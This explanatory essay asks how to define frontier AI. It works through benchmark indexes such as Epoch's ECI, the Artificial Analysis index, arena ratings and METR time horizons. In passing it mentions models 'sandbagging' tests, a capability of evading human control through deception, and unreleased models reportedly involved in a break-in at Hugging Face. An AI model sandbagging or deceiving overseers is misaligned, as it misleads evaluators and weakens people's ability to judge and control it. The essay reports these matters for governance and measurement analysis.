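# How to define the frontier of AI capability: benchmarks, releases or controllable capability

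## What people mean by frontier AI, and what the definition is used for

"Frontier AI" means the most capable artificial intelligence of its day. The term usually refers to large, general-purpose neural networks that can write, program, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, as opposed to narrow programs that only play chess or rank search results. Legislators use it to specify whom a law covers, companies use it in safety policies and advertising, and forecasters use it for the systems whose progress they are trying to predict. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed existing definitions and found no agreed one. Some are based on capability relative to other models, some on capability together with risk, and some on the computing power used in training. Some critics reject the term as hype that draws attention away from harms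 AI already causes.

Suppose a company has trained a model that beats every public one but has not released it, and its own staff do not trust it to act unsupervised. People would disagree about whether this model is the frontier. A forecaster who wants to know what AI can do would say it is. A business choosing a supplier would say it isn't, because the business cannot buy it. A regulator might care only whether the model could do serious harm, which it could do from inside the company. Someone hoping to hand real work to AI could reasonably say that people do not yet have an ability if nobody can supervise it.

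Real cases come close to this one. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic described a stronger model, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were using it heavily for coding and other work, and the company called it one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains. In November, safety emerged as another reason for holding models back. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast.

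A Chinese summary of her article, 凤凰网's *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告：内部AI模型能力过于强大，无法安全发布* (2026), reports that both companies hold models far stronger than any they have released and have trouble establishing that these are safe enough for the public. People inside and outside the companies disagree about whether to keep future frontier models in-house, and whether to continue training them at all. The summary also says that an unreleased research version of Anthropic's Claude had by then helped one of the company's mathematicians work out a line of proof for the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that unreleased models were involved in the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Defining the frontier as whatever the public can use would exclude the models involved in both cases.

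### Where the term came from

Later definitions of frontier AI mostly combine or amend the meanings given in two texts from 2023. One of them, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". A foundation model is one that learns from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include letting a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

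The definition includes the word "could" so that it covers models that might turn out to be dangerous. This was necessary because many of the rules they proposed would apply before anyone had established what a model can do. The definition left out narrow models, even dangerous ones such as a program that searches for toxic compounds, because more targeted rules seemed to suit those better.

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that no broadly capable model of 2023 yet appeared to have abilities of that kind; they had the next generation in mind. Some of them preferred instead to define frontier development by its aim of producing new and broad capabilities, so that a regulator would not have to judge danger first. A footnote quotes an earlier definition, by Toby Shevlane and others, which required a model to be near or above the level of the best existing ones and also to differ from them in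 scale, design or mix of abilities. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their own wording was too imprecise for a statute.

Later that year, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) for the AI Safety Summit it was about to host. The paper defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition does not mention danger, and "dangerous capabilities" has a separate entry in the same list of terms. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit used nearly the same phrase but widened it from models to systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) include a version in the glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with the caution that people "sometimes" use the term this way.

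Taken literally, the British wording covers only the leading model and its equals, because a slightly weaker model neither matches nor exceeds the leader. Later definitions are looser. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes general-purpose models and systems up to a year behind the best, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has its own twelve-month rule. The word "today's" is also ambiguous, since it could mean October 2023 or the day someone reads the sentence. If it means October 2023, the threshold is fixed, and many models have now passed it.

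### Models, systems and what they can do

A model is the trained network itself, and a system is the model with its tools, memory, instructions and permissions. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. A system can produce results that nobody could have predicted from a model's answer to a single question. OpenAI, for example, resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, by using many agents (models equipped to pursue a goal with tools). Ravindran and colleagues put the number at around 10,000 agents, which ran for 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text.

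Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the network learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. Later, in reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for good results, such as a correct proof or a program that works. Recent gains have come increasingly from this later training and from giving models more computing time when they answer, so two systems that share a base model can differ greatly in capability.

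Raw capability is what a system can do when its abilities are fully drawn out, whether or not anyone could oversee or stop it. Testers try to get a model to show its best performance, a process called elicitation, but they rarely know when they have finished. Anderljung and colleagues warned that further training, better prompts and added software could bring out abilities that tests before release had missed. A model may also "sandbag", that is, perform below its ability in a test. Results also depend on the number of attempts. Ravindran and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement learning improved a model's accuracy on a single try, yet the base model matched or beat it when given many tries. A test result is therefore best read as a lower bound, because a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. A success does establish the ability, provided the model had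 not seen the answers in training.

Two more terms concern access. An internal model is one that its developer uses or tests but has not released, and outsiders often know very little about it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download, so the developer cannot recall it after release. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. This estimate depends on how the frontier is defined, because it comes from common benchmarks, which mostly cover models that outsiders can test. The lag would presumably be longer if measured against the best internal models.

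### Three distinctions

A relative definition places a model by comparison with others. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) uses a purely relative definition, the largest and most capable systems at the time of writing. Some model is then always at the frontier, even if progress stops. An absolute definition sets a bar that does not depend on other models, such as the ability to help a novice make a weapon. The number of models that meet it could go from none to fifty within a few years. An absolute bar can still move. Anderljung and colleagues point out that if society's defences improve, a model that was once dangerous enough to count may no longer be.

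It also matters whether a definition describes the system itself or its situation. Releasing a model doesn't change its weights or abilities, but *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) defines a frontier model as one at the top of what is available to the public, so the frontier depends partly on what companies decide to release. Oversight is also part of the situation, because a developer with better monitoring can safely use more of a model's ability without retraining it.

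*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for computing power, and lets the boundary shift with tools, permissions and operating environment. Adding tools changes the system but not the model, so anyone who says an AI has reached the frontier needs to specify whether they mean the model or the system.

Saying that a model leads the field is different from approving of it. OpenAI uses "frontier" as praise when it calls GPT-5.4 a frontier model designed for demanding professional work, while Anderljung and colleagues' paper uses the word to mark a possible danger to the public. Neither judgement follows from being ahead. Someone can say that an untrustworthy internal model leads the field and still think that nobody should release it. The more worrying mistake seems to be reserving the word for well-behaved systems, because the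 strongest and least governable model might then lose the label, and its developer might escape the legal duties that come with it.

### What a definition is for

There may be no definition of frontier AI that is best for every purpose. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 101 definitions of advanced AI, recommends starting from the purpose of a definition. Four purposes stand out for "frontier".

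Forecasters need a quantity that they can measure and that keeps its meaning for years. Otherwise, a change in the trend may reflect only a change in what is being measured. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a metric that works today may work less well in a year, and gives the example of the amount of pretraining, an early test for which models a regulation covers. Internal models leave a gap in forecasters' data, because the latest model may be one that nobody outside the company can see.

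Lawmakers need a definition to meet more requirements. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett, whose criteria the institute's review adopts, holds that a legal definition should catch neither too much nor too little, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. The term is already causing confusion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) records that public comments mixed up frontier AI, foundation models and artificial general intelligence. A definition based on general tests can also miss dangerous systems, because a system with specialised training can be dangerous in one field and still score poorly on those tests. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* says that "frontier AI" suits the most advanced models of the moment, and that governance should extend beyond those models.

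Anderljung and colleagues add that a developer should be able to tell before training whether the rules will apply. This is in tension with linking the definition to harm, because a company can plan how much computing power a training run will take, but nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. This is why statutes set thresholds on training compute.

Legal definitions of older technologies have gone out of date or left loopholes. In the 1990s, American export controls covered "high-performance computers", at first those above 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that officials had to change the figure six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking,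 putting them in orbit.

The third use is in companies' safety commitments. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These typically take an if-then form: if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability, the company will apply certain safeguards. A definition for this purpose has to identify such models early. Microsoft's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), uses general benchmarks in areas such as reasoning, autonomy and software engineering to find early signs of high-risk abilities in its most advanced models, followed by a deeper assessment to determine the level of risk. The UK government suggested making thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also noted that a model can do harm without being released,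 through theft, a leak or use inside the company, which is a good reason for safety commitments to apply before launch.

Definitions are probably least reliable when they are used to claim leadership, because whoever makes the claim gains from choosing the definition. According to work by Murdick and others cited in the institute's review, the definition of "AI research" affected which metrics people used to compare countries and laboratories, and so which ones appeared to be ahead. A company can likewise pick the test on which it scores best. A definition used for such claims has to be hard to game, and rivals and customers have to be able to check the result.

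Across the four uses, a good definition is measurable, stable over time, hard to game and linked to something that matters. These criteria conflict. Training compute is fairly easy to count, but it can become a worse indicator of ability over time. Lawmakers care about dangerous capability, which is hard to establish.

The frontier of AI capability has been defined in six ways. The benchmark account puts it at the highest score on a standard test or on an index that combines many tests. The demonstration account puts it at the hardest tasks an AI system has completed. On the release account, it is the best model a company has made available. The compute account sets a high threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The prediction account ranks base models by how well they predict unseen text. The control account puts the frontier at the most a system can do while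 people can still see what it is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it in time, so a stronger model that nobody can oversee lies beyond the frontier.

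## The frontier as the highest benchmark score

When journalists write that one AI company has overtaken another, they usually mean that its model scores higher on a test. In early September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's best model ranked tenth on a closely watched index and that many insiders doubted the company could still catch up with the frontier. By early November, a Google model ranked first on the same index.

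On the benchmark account, a model is at the frontier if no other model scores clearly higher on a broad set of tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The set of tests must be broad to exclude a model that excels at one kind of puzzle and little else. "Clearly" means by more than the measurement error, so several models can share the frontier. The account defines the frontier relative to other models and concerns raw capability. It covers only models that somebody has tested, with whatever harness (the software that gives a model tools and repeated attempts) the tester used.

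One benchmark is not enough to identify the frontier, because models of different ability may all score 0% or close to 100%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models approach full marks. People who want to know who leads therefore mostly look at a composite index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

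### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch's own composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper Epoch wrote with Google DeepMind researchers. Its method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where statisticians use it to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch uses it to compare models tested on different benchmarks.

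Each model gets one number, its ability C. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them with an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. A more able model should score higher and a less able one lower. The slope determines how fast the expected score changes with ability around that midpoint.

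Suppose a benchmark has difficulty 160 and slope 0.1, and two models have abilities of 170 and 174. For the first model, α(C − D) is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which gives an expected score of about 73%. For the second it is 1.4, which gives about 80%. A test with several hundred questions would probably reveal that gap. On an easier benchmark with the same slope and difficulty 130, the expected scores are 98.2% and 98.8%. The models still differ by 4 points in ability, but a few badly worded questions could hide the second model's lead.

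Real benchmarks differ a lot in slope. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain 2.77 divided by the slope, which is about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark is good at separating models of nearly equal ability, but only over a narrow range.

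Epoch infers the abilities (C), difficulties (D) and slopes (α) from a table of benchmark scores by finding the values that best fit them. The table has many gaps because most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, but the method works because the results overlap. If models A and B both have scores on benchmark 1, and models B and C both have scores on benchmark 2, Epoch can compare A with C through B, even though A and C have no benchmark in common. For the 2025 paper, Epoch AI linked about 40 benchmarks and 200 models in this way.

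The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, and so would doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 160 means only that a model is half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

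The curve still has this form, but Epoch now fits it with Bayesian statistics, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best guess. A model's published ECI is the mean of its range, and Epoch reports a 90% interval around it. Epoch also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, assuming that noise is largest for scores near 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. To qualify, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, where the curve is steep enough to be informative. The two anchor models have no interval because they define the scale.

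For anyone using ECI to say who is at the frontier, the intervals matter as much as the scores. They define "clearly higher" by how often one model scores above the other across the plausible values. A model that scores higher 95% of the time leads, but at 60% the two are tied for practical purposes.

### Averages and paired votes

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently of their developers, takes the simpler approach of running models on the same tests under the same conditions and averaging the results. Version 5 of its Intelligence Index, launched on 27 October, combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In one of the coding tests, a model changes the code of a real software project and is marked on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change.

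Raschka (2026), who keeps a public gallery of model designs, gives Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. Their average is 26, which matches the model's official total. The total does not show that the model's knowledge work score is about three times its science score.

AA-Briefcase, the largest of the knowledge-work tests, produces a rating rather than a percentage. AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compare two models' work on the same business task. Artificial Analysis uses a mixed panel because a single judge might favour work by models of its own family. It combines these comparisons with pass-or-fail checks into a rating, then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a number between 0 and 1. The test has a 15% weight, so a gain of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the index.

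Arenas do without an answer key. A visitor to a site such as LMArena types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns many thousands of votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400))

A model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of the votes, whatever the two ratings are. The formula uses the same S-shaped curve as ECI, with a rival model in place of a benchmark.

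A small lead on an arena reflects only a slight preference among voters, and it takes many votes to confirm. In 2025, Google announced that a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had gained 24 points to reach 1470, keeping its lead on LMArena. By the arena's rating formula, the new version would win about 53 votes in 100 against the old one. Distinguishing that from an even split takes roughly 800 direct votes, by the usual standard of two standard errors. A lead of 5 points would take about 19,000.

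Google also wrote in the same announcement that it had improved the model's style and formatting after earlier feedback. Better formatting wins votes and may help users, but most people wouldn't call it capability. Improvements like this can make votes and test scores diverge. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, found in early November that OpenAI's models did better on standardised tests than in people's preferences.

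### The standings in November 2026

First place on the Artificial Analysis index changed hands several times during 2026, and the index itself changed as well.

| When (2026) | Index version | First place | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0 | GPT-5.2 | 51 |
| August | 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |
| September | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 53 |
| 27 October | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
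| Early November | 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |

According to Souissi, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (then open only to selected users) led Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 60 points to 59 in the first week of November. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, a small improvement on Carbon. Artificial Analysis ranked Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so Google held first place for about three weeks.

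The index's four coding and science tests contain only 40 to 132 tasks each, and together they carry half the weight. If a model solves about half the tasks in each, chance in which tasks were included gives its total score a standard error of roughly one and a half points from those four tests alone. This estimate is crude because it treats every task as simply solved or failed, and the margin of error is narrower when two models face the same tasks, because they tend to fail on the same ones. Even so, a one-point gap probably can't establish that one model is more capable than another.

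Changes in grading shift scores by about the same amount. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that grade some of its tests and corrected errors in another test. Most scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points without any change to the model. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 58 to 59 between late October and early November, around the time Artificial Analysis regraded every model on a physics test.

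By the benchmark account, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 were level in early November. Carbon was also first on the arena, which is separate evidence in its favour, though the arena measures preferences. In late October, which models were on the frontier depended on the margin allowed. A two-point margin included Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and GPT-6 Astra (57), and a three-point margin added GPT-6.1 Sol (55). Gemini 4 Argon, Google's best model at the time, scored 50 and was outside any reasonable margin. A law or contract that used this account would need to specify the margin.

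### Why people rely on scores

Scores have advantages over the alternatives. Anyone can look them up, and someone else can rerun many of the tests and should get about the same result. Scores also put rival companies on one scale that none of them controls, which is valuable because every developer describes its newest model as the best. Meta's chief AI officer could mock Google in September because an outside tester had produced the ranking, and two months later he had no say in Google's return to the top. ECI also requires little new testing, since Epoch can work largely with existing results.

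Evidence also suggests that a single number captures something about a model's overall capability. Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

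However, this supports the account less at the very top. Much of the agreement presumably comes from models so far apart that almost any test will rank them correctly, such as a new flagship and a small or two-year-old model. The five best models of a given month are much closer together, and benchmarks can agree well about the whole field while disagreeing about which of the five is first.

### Saturation and contamination

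Saturation is a long-standing complaint about benchmarks. The version history of Artificial Analysis's index is largely a record of tests that the company added and later dropped. It added AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, in August 2025 and dropped it in January 2026, along with MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, in September. In October it replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a refined version of 1,000 questions.

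Testers keep replacing easy tests with harder ones, so scores from different versions no longer measure the same thing. In the table above, the leading score falls from 63 in August to 53 in September, although the models had not got worse. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August, and Artificial Analysis reported a score of 51 for it on version 4.3 the following month. Raschka stores the version and date with every score in his gallery because a difference between versions may reflect the tests as much as the models.

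ECI exists partly to solve this problem. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty, so a high score on an easy old test and a middling score on a hard new one can translate into the same ability. Artificial Analysis has launched a separate Progress Index, meant to track capability over time on one continuous scale. But if every available benchmark is nearly saturated, both indexes can show that a new model is at least as good as its predecessors but not how much better it is. Harder tests that would show this are getting more expensive to make, because their designers have to find tasks that take skilled people days and then pay people to attempt them.

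Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers end up in a model's training data, so that the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Developers can also tune a model towards a known style of test without training it on the actual questions. Both raise the model's score without necessarily improving its ability.

The usual remedy is to keep the questions or answers private. Tests that do this made up 40% of the Artificial Analysis index in version 4.2, 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5. But outsiders cannot check private questions for errors and have to trust the tester, which weakens the claim that scores are public and repeatable. Secrecy is also incomplete, because anyone who tests a company's model over the internet has to send the questions to that company's computers.

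Epoch AI has noted some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune more aggressively to benchmarks, so public scores may understate how far behind these models are. The change in scores when version 5 of the index launched is consistent with this. Most of the index's weight moved to private tests, and the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Version 5 also has harder tasks and a different mix of subjects, so contamination may explain only part of the change, or none of it. Still, the earlier gap would have led readers to think that open-weight developers were nearly level with the leader.

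### Selection, by companies and by testers

ECI uses some scores reported by developers, which Epoch AI acknowledges may be cherry-picked. It also includes results from Epoch AI's own tests and from independent leaderboards. These are published whether they are good or bad, so including them reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

Arenas have had a more specific problem with selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper, showed that some large companies could privately test many versions of a model on the arena and make public only the one that did best. It counted 27 such versions from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions, and each rating has a measurement error of 10 points. On average, the best of the 27 will be rated about 20 points too high by luck, which is close to the jump that Google announced for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

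Trying several versions and releasing the one people like best is ordinary product development, and the chosen version may really be better. But it is unfair to use the same votes both to choose the winner and to report its rating. An arena can correct this by discarding the votes from the private trial and rating the released model on new ones. It can also publish how many versions each company tried.

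Testers also choose which tests to include, and even choices made in good faith can decide which model ranks first. At the start of September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 alone led Artificial Analysis's index. Later that month, Artificial Analysis replaced two of the index's eleven components with harder or broader ones, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were then tied at 53. Fable 5.1 scored higher on the business projects of AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Astra scored higher on automating office workflows and on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it solved 59.1% of the tasks and Fable 5.1 solved 52.0%.

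Terminal-Bench has a weight of 10%, so Astra's lead of 7 percentage points there was worth 0.7 points on the index. Doubling that weight at the expense of a test on which the models were level would have put Astra ahead. Halving it in the same way would have put Fable 5.1 ahead. No fact about the two models determines the correct weight. It depends on how much one cares about work in a computer terminal compared with, say, reading long documents. (The tie also hid a difference in cost: Astra averaged $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 $7.63.)

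ECI has no weights set by hand, but its fit still favours whichever abilities the available benchmarks cover. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single ability with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and success on older question-and-answer tests. It also places groups of people on the same scales. It estimates that by the summer of 2026, models had passed every human group on the science axis, though according to the paper this may reflect breadth of recall more than doing actual science. Models were just reaching the level of skilled generalists on the agentic axis and still trailed human experts on fluid intelligence. The human comparisons are uncertain because four of the statistical model's ten runs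 settled on a second solution, which moves the projected dates at which AI models overtake people by months or years.

With four axes, there may be no single leader. One model could be first in science and another in agentic work, and the frontier would then consist of every model that no rival beats on every axis. This definition is more faithful to the evidence but less convenient, because adding axes lets more models onto the frontier, and with enough axes nearly every developer could claim a place.

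### Index points are not equal units

Even if every score were honest and every test well chosen, the scores might not show how far apart models are in capability. On a thermometer, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. Critics of capability graphs argue that AI capability has no such equal steps, so the graphs have no good vertical axis. They accept that one model can be more capable than another, but not that the gap between them can be called twice the gap between two others. The psychologist Joel Michell has long raised the same objection to the measurement of human intelligence.

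By contrast, Epoch AI describes the scale of its index, the ECI, as linear, so in theory a 10-point jump should be equally impressive at 100 and at 140. It treats a change in the slope of the trend as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI.

The critics' best illustration is the relation between ECI and the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that a model completes at a given success rate. When Epoch launched ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Suppose three models have ECIs of 130, 140 and 150, and the first has a time horizon of one hour. The others would then have horizons of about 4 and 16 hours. The two steps are equal in ECI points, but in hours the second is four times as large as the first (12 hours against 3). Both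 scales rank the models identically, yet a graph of ECI would show steady progress and a graph of time horizons would show rapid acceleration. We cannot tell from the scores which graph shows the growth of capability itself.

ECI's units come from the S-shaped curve, which Epoch assumed. On that curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in ability as a rise from 88% to 95%. With a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the first rise counts for more than three times as much as the second. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried both, and they fitted the data almost equally well: the curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the line 86.8%. These results don't establish that the curve is the right choice, but it is a sensible convention, and the choice makes little difference in the middle range.

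An odd result in the paper may be a symptom of this. The paper estimates that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may be twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people were more impressed by the earlier one. It offers two explanations. Many notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which made the change feel gradual, and scores for the oldest models are sparse. A critic of the scale would say that the two jumps have no true ratio, so neither the public's impression nor the index's estimate could be wrong.

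Arena ratings have equal units in the sense that a 50-point lead means winning 57% of the votes anywhere on the scale, but they measure how often a model wins, not how much better its answers are. A model that wins nine votes in ten against a rival has nine times as many wins, which doesn't mean it writes nine times as well. Similarly, on a benchmark with a given slope, each extra point of ability on ECI multiplies the odds of success by a fixed amount, but this doesn't show how much more useful or dangerous the model is.

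Comparing several of these scales gives the strongest evidence that their trends mean something. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress from around 2024 on ECI, on time horizons and on an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not on an index built from WeirdML. The acceleration began around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Agreement between different measures is harder to dismiss as an effect of one arbitrary scale. But many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning also appeared in 2024, and these were the subjects the new models were best at. If the tests shifted towards the models' strengths as those models arrived, several measures could show the same acceleration without independently confirming it. A real acceleration in those subjects seems likely, but its size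 and whether it extends to capability in general are much less certain.

This objection does not affect many common claims, because they depend only on an ordering. Examples are the claims that a model leads the field, beats its predecessor or has passed a fixed score. The benchmark account of the frontier also depends only on an ordering, provided it comes with a margin of error. The same is true of a lag in time. Open-weight models are six months behind if a leading model first reached their present score six months ago, and stretching or squeezing the scale would not change that date.

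Other claims do need equal units, such as claims that progress has sped up, that a company has doubled its lead, or that each tenfold increase in computing power produces the same gain. The reported growth of the open-weight gap from 3 points to 12 doesn't show that the gap quadrupled, because a point on version 5 isn't the same size as a point on the previous version.

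## The frontier as demonstrated performance on hard tasks

The demonstration account puts the frontier at the hardest work that some AI system has verifiably done, regardless of the system's rank or who has access to it. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). This result counts under this definition, although the benchmark account could not place the model because public leaderboards mostly leave out internal models.

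On this definition, the frontier is the raw capability that whole systems have demonstrated, including their tools and repeated attempts, since these are usually part of how the work got done. It is also cumulative, so a record still stands if the system that set it is no longer available. Rank on an index is a poor substitute for demonstrated performance, because the system that leads overall may not lead at a particular job. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had the highest score on Epoch's composite index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 points to 167.

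Applying the account requires defining what makes a task hard and what success rate a system must reach. Most of the disagreement is about the success rate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely used unit of difficulty is human time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure for measuring it.

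METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks in their field as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, it counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or a time from its quality checks. It then gives the model a harness, has it try each task six times, and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

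Next comes a curve of success against task length. METR (2026) gives the formula as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task for people, and METR fits h and β separately for each model. The curve has the same S-shape as the one behind Epoch's index, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, so h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives:

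80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest measured horizon in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. With a slope of about 0.6, the curve matches both numbers and predicts 95% success on tasks that take a person five minutes, 82% on one-hour tasks and 33% on 40-hour tasks.

The same model has a horizon of half a day or an hour, depending on the reliability required. A strict reading of the demonstration account would put the frontier beyond both, because it would also count the week-long tasks that the model completes one time in three. Between 2023 and the start of 2026, horizons on METR's newer tasks doubled about every 131 days. At that pace, a tenfold gap takes about 14 months to close, so two people who agree on all the data could still disagree by more than a year about when AI became able to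 do a given job.

The same curve implies a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds for Opus 4.6, but that figure probably reflects the curve more than the model's reliability. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for people. It is a poor guide to how long an AI works, since AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours can still have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

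### How firm the numbers are

Estimates of the longest time horizons are not very certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. In January she had predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low.

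The interval is wide because few tasks are long enough to challenge the best models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks. Only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A handful of tasks can change a model's measured time horizon a lot. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed five machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well. METR also tried replacing the model's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The 50% horizon dropped from about 12 hours to 9, even though the record was strictly better, because removing failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. The 80% horizon nearly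 doubled.

The human timings are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of them fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. METR also ignores failed human attempts when it averages, which makes tasks that some people failed look easier than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for those failures raises the models' horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor does not change their growth rate.

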